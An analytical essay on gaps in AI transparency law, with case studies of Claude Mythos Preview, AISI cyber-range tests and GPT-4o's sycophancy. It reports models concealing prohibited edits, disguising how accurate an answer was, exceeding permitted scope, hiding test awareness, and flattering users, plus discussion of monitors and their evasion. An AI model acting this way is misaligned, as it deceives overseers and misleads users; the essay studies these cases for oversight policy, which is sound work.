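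Attempts at concealment were much rarer, occurring in under 0.001 percent of interactions in internal testing. In one case the model came across the answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. In another it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic found no clear case of a cover-up in the final version. It believes the earlier versions were trying to finish their tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

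The review had not revealed this danger. Anthropic says it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble arose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use inside the company. An honest and thorough risk report written on 24 February could therefore still have missed the main finding.

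### When each report fell due

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as unreleased because the general public cannot buy it. Under California's definition, however, Anthropic deployed the model when it gave it to partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic therefore had to publish a transparency report by 7 April, and the system card could serve as one. Anthropic chose to describe individual incidents in the card, though the law did not require this.

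The main dates, with the duties that attached to them, were these:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What fell due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 24 February | Anthropic holds its 24-hour review | Nothing to file, though SB 53 requires a published framework that covers such reviews |
| 24 February | Staff start using an early version | No public report; any assessment of the risk belongs in the next internal-use summary |
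| Before 7 April, exact date unpublished | A small set of customers gets early access | California transparency report, unless the main purpose was development or evaluation; EU Model Report, if this placed the model on the EU market |
| 26 March | Thirty days of internal use have passed | A published discussion of risk under Anthropic's own policy, if the internal deployment met its conditions |
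| About 1 April | SB 53 has been in force for three months | Internal-use summary to Cal OES, if Anthropic files by calendar quarter |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives partners access | California transparency report at the latest; EU Model Report, if access extended to the EU market |
| 30 April | Thirty days have passed since the quarter ended | New York internal-use summary, had the RAISE Act been in force |

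Illinois's law was not in force either, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the EU rules.

The early access programme is the least clear case. Anthropic says it released the model to a small set of customers through a "limited research access program" after the first internal use, but gives no date. California's exception applies if those customers were mainly evaluating the model. If they were mainly using it for their own work, the transparency report was due when they got access, which may have been weeks before 7 April.

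A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.0 called for Anthropic to publish a risk discussion within 30 days of some internal deployments, and the post argues that giving customers early access may have required one immediately. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, 12 days after the 30-day mark. Even if that was late, it would not necessarily have broken California law, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, and Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for regulatory purposes.

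A summary filed on 1 April would have reached Cal OES five weeks after internal use began and six days before the announcement. On a different quarterly cycle, the first summary to mention the model could have arrived after the announcement. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, but that such periods have since shortened. Quarterly filing suits a six-month period of internal use much better than a six-week one.

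The cover-ups may also have been reportable incidents. Keeping forbidden edits out of a change history fits California's deception category fairly well, but it is again harder to establish that the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the category requires. Anthropic rated the overall risk from the final model's autonomous actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives some support to both a yes and a no. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic filed a report.

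### Models that no customer receives

Much less is public about two cases from OpenAI. The company paused internal deployment of a long-horizon model, meant for tasks with many steps, after incidents that it voluntarily disclosed in July 2026. No state law required it to publish the incidents, and pausing a model's internal use does not trigger a filing. An assessment finished just after a quarterly filing in early July could have waited until October to reach Cal OES.

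OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it had permission to do.

Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use or test before release, because no third party has received it for use. They can therefore keep results private for a model they judge too risky to release, even though they would have to publish them if they judged it safe enough, so the public may learn the least about the models that most worried their developers.

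There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A model that nobody uses poses little danger to the public, and companies might be slower to cancel a release if they then had to publish embarrassing results. But employees can still use a model after its release is cancelled, and that use could carry much of the risk that led the company to withhold it.

If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, it would have to send Cal OES a summary of that assessment, which could fill part of the gap. A useful summary would explain what the model did outside its scope, which systems it could reach, whether monitoring detected this, and whether staff still had access. SB 53 requires developers' frameworks to cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use, and the test results appear relevant to that risk.

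The summary might also omit all of this. OpenAI could treat the tests as preparation for a release, and therefore as part of assessing deployment rather than internal use. It could also conclude that going outside an authorised scope falls well short of a catastrophic risk. Both positions could be defensible, and Cal OES would have trouble challenging them without seeing the tests.

One duty in the European Union's AI Act depends on computing power instead of release. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a general-purpose model meets the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or once the provider knows that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the duty can arise before training ends. But the Act's exclusion of models still in research or development again complicates this.

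The duty to notify probably applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI meant to sell the model, and a deadline tied to training would make little sense if it began only at the sale. If the model was a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier notification may have covered it. The argument is weaker for a model that a company builds only for itself, like the research model that did most of the hacking in the July breach. In either case, the notification is meant to show that a model has met the threshold, so the Commission would learn that the model existed but not that it had acted outside its scope.

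### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper (2026) described the underlying problems in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* in January, before either model became public. They compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, and found that these measures have unclear scope, rely on assessments at fixed points while systems keep changing, and give regulators too little information to check developers' claims.

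The clearest example of uncertain scope is the word "extensively" in SB 53 and RAISE. Both laws require a developer's framework to cover how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper ask whether it refers to how long the model is used, how much it is used, how closely the company has tied it into its systems, or how far staff rely on its output.

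The word may matter less than they suggest. It limits the duty to describe a review before internal use, but not the separate duties to assess the risk of internal use and to send summaries. Mythos Preview would have met any sensible definition, because Anthropic describes the model as heavily used. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because a few weeks of testing by a small team may not count as extensive, even if the tests give the model access to sensitive systems.

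A more serious dispute is whether the EU Act covers internal use at all. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, and to AI systems that it places on the market or puts into service, which includes supplying a system for its own use. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal use normally means connecting a model to tools and company infrastructure, so on this reading the Act covers most models that developers use internally.

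Under the same recital, however, the duties for models should not apply to a provider's own model when it is used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Anthropic could argue that an internal coding assistant meets this description. A regulator could answer that a model which helps to write and train the next commercial model is essential to that product. The regulator's argument seems stronger for Mythos Preview, given how widely Anthropic used it in research and training, but a recital only guides interpretation, and the question remains open. Delaney and colleagues are more cautious than Kwon and Casper, and say only that the EU framework "arguably" covers internal use. They rely mainly on the Code of Practice, which defines "use" to include use by the developer.

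Kwon and Casper observe that regulators mainly see the developer's framework when a model is purely internal, because the Model Report is tied to placing a model on the market. But if Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market, the AI Office should also receive the detailed Model Report. This broad reading of the Act, which Kwon and Casper hold, would close much of the gap they describe.

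The second problem is that compliance checks happen at particular moments, while an internal model can gain new training, tools and permissions at any time. It can do so without the fixed versions that customers expect, and it may change a lot within a quarter. Developers also decide for themselves when a change is large enough to report. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times during internal use, partly in response to the incidents, so the model that its partners received in April was slightly different from the one that had caused them.

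Kwon and Casper's last concern is that a regulator cannot ask about a model it does not know exists. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which companies to ask. Registration under RAISE will identify the developers but not the models they use internally. The paper contrasts these arrangements with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial protocols before a drug reaches the market.

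The claim that internal deployment generates no outside signals is too strong, since the breach at Hugging Face produced thousands of them on another company's servers. But it holds for most internal use, which leaves no traces outside the developer.

These gaps are hard to close because a company that uses a model to speed up its research is both doing useful work with it and testing it, so any boundary between development and deployment will be partly arbitrary. Rules that exempt too little research could burden harmless experiments, while a broad exemption would let companies describe ordinary operations as research.

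### How internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they used internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the removal of this requirement among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Developers would instead send summaries confidentially to the state's emergency office. The amendments had appeared in print only late the week before, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

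Some confidentiality makes sense, but the bill already had a way to provide it. Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Legislators could have applied the same rule to internal-use summaries. The public would then at least have known that a summary existed, what its conclusions were, and how much had been removed.

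Government offices also seem less free to share the summaries than other reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists incident reports and employees' reports, but not internal-use summaries, among the documents that the emergency office or the Attorney General may pass on. The yearly report to the Legislature covers incidents but not these summaries, so legislators would have little basis for judging the summaries' quality.

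The law also sets almost no requirements for a summary's contents, so a developer could send two paragraphs or two hundred pages. Two proposals from 2026 try to define what a summary should include.

### Two proposals for better reports

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, offer a list of questions in four categories:

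- *Capabilities*: how the internal model differs from the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research ability, and what share of internal computing goes to such models.
- *Usage*: what tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- *Safety mitigations*: what safeguards exist, how the developer has tried to break them, and how the model does on tests for misaligned behaviour.
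- *Governance*: what uses the developer forbids, who has access, what behaviour it watches for, and what it will do if it sees any.

They would start with four items they consider valuable and easy to provide: the behaviours a developer monitors and how it plans to respond to them, the main differences in capability from public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review. Developers would report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days.

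Their definition of internal deployment covers models used for privileged tasks, such as AI research, training and safety testing, whether or not customers can use the same model. Kwon and Casper's definition covers only models that stay exclusively inside the company. Mythos Preview would have stopped meeting the narrower definition once outsiders had access, although Anthropic's staff went on using it for the same work.

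The standard from Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that using the model internally is acceptably safe. The safety case must address both an AI system that misbehaves on its own and an employee or contractor who misuses it. For each, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity. An AI system's means include its hacking skill and its ability to act covertly. Evidence about its motive comes from misbehaviour in tests and in use, and its opportunity depends on permissions and monitoring. For insiders, the evidence includes how much the model would help someone build a weapon, how the company vets its staff, and who can access the model's weights.

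This structure shows what a safety claim rests on. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of means to fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments from opportunity depend on safeguards that testers must regularly try to break. Over time, safety claims will have to rest more on motive, the hardest of the three to measure.

Under the IAPS standard, a report on Mythos Preview would have been due earlier. The standard calls for a comprehensive update within 14 days when a new model significantly undermines the existing safety case. Counting from 24 February, the update would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. It might not have covered the incidents, but the standard also requires a new safety case after a serious and unforeseen incident.

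The two proposals also differ on incidents. Under the IAPS standard, developers would report any concerning autonomous behaviour in internal use, with a deliberately low threshold. Charnock and colleagues discuss the value of disclosing recent incidents, but their questions cover only what behaviour a developer monitors and how it would respond. Anthropic could have answered those truthfully without mentioning the few dozen incidents. Adding a question about what the monitoring had found since the last report would fix this.

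The IAPS standard judges internal use by its *marginal* risk, the risk beyond what publicly available AI already poses. This keeps attention on new risks, but the standard loosens as public models become more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that developers may excuse weak internal governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is worse.

### A sample report for Mythos Preview

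Two facts affect how much to trust the evidence about Claude Mythos Preview's motives. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined the model's internal workings and found that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic had also accidentally trained the model against its own written reasoning. Overseers read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing, and such training can teach the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic is uncertain how much this affected the final version.

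| Part of the report | Public facts | Still blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities (means) | Far more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model; can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided; staff reported a fourfold productivity gain on average | Share of internal computing that goes to unreleased models |
| Behaviour (motive) | A few dozen significant incidents, nearly all in earlier versions; rare cover-ups; frequent unspoken suspicion of tests | Date of each incident and the version involved |
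| Usage (opportunity) | Coding, data generation, research, training and security work, some of it with little human involvement; no power to manage access controls | Share of training changes that a human expert reviewed |
| Safety mitigations | 24-hour review before wide internal use; automated monitoring of transcripts; changes to training after incidents | Details that Anthropic redacted |
| Governance and insiders | A security standard that does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders | Number of staff with access, including to versions without safeguards; number flagged as possible risks |
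| Developer's conclusion | Risk from the model's autonomous actions very low, but higher than for earlier models | Cal OES's view, if it has formed one |

A confidential summary at Cal OES may fill in some of the blanks. The row on insiders has the most blanks, partly because Anthropic limited its April risk assessment to actions the model might take on its own and excluded deliberate misuse by people. The most useful missing figure is probably the share of training changes that experts review. It would show how likely someone was to notice if the model had tampered with its successor, and publishing it would reveal very little to competitors.

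### Trade secrets and security

The strongest commercial objection is that if a company discloses how much computing power it uses for internal models, competitors may learn that a new model is coming or that the company has begun to automate its research. They might then speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues accept this and suggest publishing rounded or normalised figures, and giving exact ones only to regulators or to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. Information about how a new model relates to earlier ones could go to regulators at once and to the public after a delay.

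They are less worried about descriptions of what models do inside a company. Developers already publish some of this. For example, OpenAI said its researchers had used its coding model to debug the training of later versions. A general description would reveal little more, and details of particular workflows could stay private.

Security is a harder problem because a description of a monitoring system can help someone evade it. Models themselves may be among the readers to worry about, and Delaney and colleagues advise developers to consider this when deciding what to redact. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between the methods a developer uses to shape a model's behaviour, which it can usually describe safely, and the specific safeguards that catch violations, which it should share only through secure channels. The IAPS standard puts everything about insider threats into a confidential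 annex, just as companies rarely publish the results of attempts to break into their own systems.

Controlled disclosure to outsiders can also improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Redaction does not resolve every objection. A company may still fear looking careless, and one that expects to publish its findings may search less thoroughly for problems. Charnock and colleagues reply that confidential reviews make companies more willing to accept scrutiny. They admit that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate, but helping regulators make that judgment is a large part of the reports' purpose.

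Their answer on accuracy is less convincing. They acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but argue that developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record can be held against them later. That works for a public framework or system card. But an internal-use summary in California is confidential, so the people most able to spot a false statement, such as rival researchers and former employees, will probably never read it. It would help to require, as Delaney and colleagues propose, full test methods in a technical annex, the strongest arguments against the developer's conclusion, and a reason for every omission. An official at Cal OES with no access to the model could then at least see which questions the developer had declined to answer.

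## How capabilities change between reports: UK cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer version with the same product name had completed it in 6 of 10. The public learned of the change from AISI because the reporting rules largely left Anthropic to decide whether the model had changed enough to need a new report.

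### The simulated attack

AISI's simulation, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a practice network built for attacks. It tests whether a model can link many separate skills into one long operation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from a first survey of the network to full control of it, that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it.

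In April, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A real company would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

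Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI wrote that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases".

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with about 26 to 88 percent. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. AISI would have needed roughly 42 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting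 a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

The Cooling Tower results also suggest improvement: the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, while the April version never did. But even if the April version had also made ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Together, the two results favour a real improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

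A single completion shows that a model can do a task, so having few attempts matters less for that question. The April test had already shown this for The Last Ones, and the May test showed it for Cooling Tower. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten attempts in a row about 6 percent of the time.

### Three ways a capability can change under one name

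The most obvious way a model's capabilities can change between reports is further training, which alters the model itself. Developers often keep training a model after they start using it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and save many checkpoints, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

A model can also do better without any change to its weights if it uses more computation per answer, because it can reason for longer, check its work, or try another approach. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this for AISI by giving models far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about as much on Humanity's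 Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The gains differed widely between models and were very small on some tests, such as HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning and where scores rose by only 0.3 points.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A developer that keeps testing with the same small budget may therefore understate its models' capabilities by more with each generation. Its report could be accurate for that budget, but a customer who pays for ten times as many tokens could get a noticeably more capable model.

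The remaining way is to give the model better tools or surrounding software, often called a harness. The harness controls what the model sees, what it can do, and how it keeps track of earlier work. It can also let the model try again. When McFadyen and colleagues let models answer Humanity's Last Exam questions repeatedly, the share answered correctly at least once rose by about 9 percentage points without feedback on whether an answer was right, and by about 25 points with it.

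The models were the same in both cases, so the 16-point difference came from the information the software gave them. A standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Someone assessing danger mostly needs results from a harness designed to help a particular model, because these are closer to what that model can do when well equipped. But customers and outside programmers can build harnesses too, and the best one may not exist when the developer writes its report.

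### How far a capability can move in one reporting interval

If a measure doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) over a reporting interval of *D* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, 2.8 in six, and 8 in twelve.

Four months is close to current estimates. AISI tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on cyber tasks was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster trend.

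METR keeps a similar series for software tasks. AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time at 80 percent reliability is 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research tested models on offensive cyber tasks with ten security professionals and found a longer doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, at a 50 percent success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

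Each estimate gives a different amount of growth between reports:

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months (software tasks, METR's data as calculated by AISI) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months (cyber tasks, AISI, February 2026) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 5.7 months (cyber tasks, Lyptus Research) | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
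| 8 months (cyber tasks, AISI, November 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

The three-month column matches the interval between internal-use summaries in California and New York, and the twelve-month column matches the yearly review of a developer's framework. Filing delays add to these intervals. Under New York's timetable, an assessment can be nearly four months old when the state receives it, long enough for almost one doubling at the fastest rate in the table.

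These figures are rough. They describe the length of tasks a model can handle, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. AISI's cyber estimate also depends on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the human times for most of the suite are experts' guesses. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the growth in one quarter does not depend much on which models AISI includes.

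### Why a smooth trend misses dangerous thresholds

A growth rate describes average progress across many tasks. Officials usually want to know when a model will be able to do a particular dangerous task, and it can gain that ability suddenly even while the average rises steadily.

A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase its chance of completing a long attack. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row and has the same independent chance of success at each. If that chance is 90 percent, the model completes the attack about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent it does so 19 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 72 percent of the time. The steps in The Last Ones vary in difficulty, so this is a simplification. Under these assumptions, though, raising the chance of success per step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would raise the completion rate from 3 in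 10 attempts to 6 in 10.

Later in 2026, AISI itself underestimated how soon a model would solve one of its tests. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

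OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Success on this range therefore went from no runs to every completed run within about a quarter. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 11 successes in 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. When results are this consistent, about ten runs are enough to show a difference from a model that always fails.

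The result is limited evidence of how the models would perform in real attacks. AISI ran them without their cyber safeguards. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login credentials. The network also had no security team trying to stop them, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* points out.

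Developers' own thresholds are even harder to place on a trend line. OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", but said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level. A time horizon in hours does not show when a model reaches Critical, because that level depends on how well defended the targets are and how original the attack is.

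### When a changed model needs a new report

Under the state laws, a changed model needs a new transparency report if it has been "substantially modified", but the laws do not define that phrase. Kwon and Casper explain that both SB 53 and RAISE require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to require disclosure. The developer chooses the criteria and must then follow them. Illinois's yearly audits will check compliance from 2028. METR describes these audits as procedural, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its criteria even if the criteria were too loose to be useful.

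The word "modified" fits further training better than it fits a larger token budget or a new harness, which leave the model itself unchanged. A developer could therefore reasonably conclude that neither of these requires a new report, even if the harness raises the model's scores considerably. The developer could avoid this gap by including tools and computation in its own criteria, but the laws do not clearly require that.

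The EU Code of Practice is broader. Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their earlier justification for accepting a model's risks. Its examples include giving a model access to more tools and using more computation per answer. Kwon and Casper note that the provider still makes this judgment and the AI Office relies on the provider to report it.

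The Code also calls for regular updates. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has the developer fully reassess its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The developer can skip this if the model and its tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The template also cites European Commission guidance that treats later development by the same provider as part of the existing model's lifecycle, not as a new model.

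Under that guidance, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint would not have needed its own Model Report, but the existing report might have needed an update if the model was on the EU market. The checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, which is good evidence of a material change. Anthropic might well have been right to reply that its earlier justification already assumed strong cyber abilities, which was why it had given the model only to selected partners.

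California's rule was less likely to produce the evidence. Giving the checkpoint to AISI for evaluation did not count as deployment. Anthropic would have had to publish a new transparency report only if it had also made the checkpoint available to partners for their own work and judged it substantially modified. Any assessment of risk from Anthropic's own use of the checkpoint would have gone into a confidential summary.

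Even a careful developer can miss a large change made in small steps. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal system that a company assesses in January. In February, engineers fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools, and change the workflows around it. By March, the system may be far more capable than the version assessed in January. But if the company judges each change separately, it may find none material enough to require disclosure. The next quarterly summary need not include the test results that would reveal the total change.

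A measure that doubles every four months grows by only about 4 percent a week. A company that compares each week's version with the last could reasonably dismiss every increase, even though the total increase reaches about 40 percent in two months and 180 percent in six. Comparing each version with the one in the last report would avoid this problem without more frequent testing.

### Reports on a fixed schedule

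One remedy is to issue reports periodically instead of tying them to releases. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, since models can be dangerous before the public can use them. Periodic reports would cover models that staff use for months or that a company never releases. They would also take some pressure off releases. Companies are often in a hurry to launch, and a report that delays a launch is likely to be rushed by the same safety staff who are trying to finish the tests.

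A fixed schedule has the opposite weakness, because a model can become much more capable just after a report. Safeguards described in one report must therefore be strong enough for the models the company expects to have before the next. If reports come every six months and time horizons double every four, the safeguards must handle time horizons nearly three times as long as those at the last report. If progress speeds up, the company needs a larger safety margin or more frequent reports.

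Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports, issued in February and August 2026, are an example of periodic reporting. On 8 May, METR published its review of the February report's section on automated research. It published reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. An outside review is an advantage over a confidential summary that only a state office can read, but these reviews were published between seven and fourteen weeks after the reports.

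Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and developed the newer checkpoint between the two Risk Reports. It covered the model during that time in a separate risk update, published in April. This suggests that a reporting schedule works best as a minimum, with extra reports when something important changes. But the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could drop the extra reports or lengthen the schedule.

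### Repeated government tests

The evidence about the two versions of Mythos Preview exists because AISI ran the same range twice. A government tester has less reason than a developer to play down a result, and can use the same tests on models from different companies. Running the models need not be prohibitively expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 42 runs at that price would cost about $7,000, though building the range and keeping it secure probably costs much more.

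AISI could test the newer checkpoint only because Anthropic provided it. A company that shares one checkpoint and withholds the next can leave a government with accurate but outdated results. Results can also come out too late to inform customers. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, but published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

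Government testing can also stop for a time. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the limits of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. The pause was sensible, but it left officials without new results on the most dangerous cyber abilities for several weeks.

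### Updates tied to measured change

Developers could instead be required to report when a model's test results change by a set amount. METR's example framework includes a version of this, in which the developer runs quick, possibly automated tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools or opening it to new teams. If these tests show a material change, the developer does a full assessment. METR offers the template as an illustration and does not claim it is an ideal policy.

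With this approach, the frequency of reports depends on the speed of progress. If a developer had to report whenever a model's time horizon had doubled since the last report, it would report about every four months at the current rate, and less often if progress slowed. It would also have to count gradual improvements like those in the January-to-March example.

But choosing the measure is difficult. AISI's cyber suite has no task longer than 12 hours, and recent models do so well on it that AISI can calculate a time horizon only by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens per task. A rule based on the limited results would miss abilities that appear only when a model can use more computation, but without the limit the suite could not detect any further improvement. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets and stating the test conditions, which would help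 but would make each test more expensive.

Random variation could also trigger reports. If a report were due whenever two versions differed by three successes in ten attempts, two equally capable versions would trigger the rule more than a third of the time. More attempts would reduce these false alarms. But a developer could avoid reports by running few attempts with poor tools, so the rule would have to set minimum standards for testing.

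Legislators could define a material change with a numerical threshold, a list of events, or a general standard like the EU's. A threshold is easy to check but may have little to do with danger. A list of events, such as new tools or further training, is also clear, but it would include many harmless changes. A general standard can account for how a company uses a model, but it lets the developer decide whether its own change matters.

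Requiring a full assessment for every new tool would be most burdensome for models that change daily. Engineers might save up their changes or put off useful ones, including safety fixes, and safety staff would spend more time writing reports and less time looking for problems. Quick tests with a short notice to the regulator would avoid much of this delay and extra work, as long as the developer compared the results with its last full report and still produced a new one at least every six months. The notice for the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint could have been a few lines long, since AISI had already run the test.

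## Behaviour missing from developers' tests: the sycophancy of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them far too readily. OpenAI had tested the new version in several ways and most of the results were good, but no test measured sycophancy. More frequent testing, which is useful when results go out of date, would not have helped here because OpenAI would have repeated the same tests.

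### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI published two accounts within about a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company builds and tests its updates.

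OpenAI updates a model by training it further. The model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favour answers that agree with the user. It combined this signal with fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

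OpenAI has described its usual checks before a release and some of the results for this update:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Standard test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off; some worried about its tone and style; none explicitly raised sycophancy |
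| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | None published in the two accounts |
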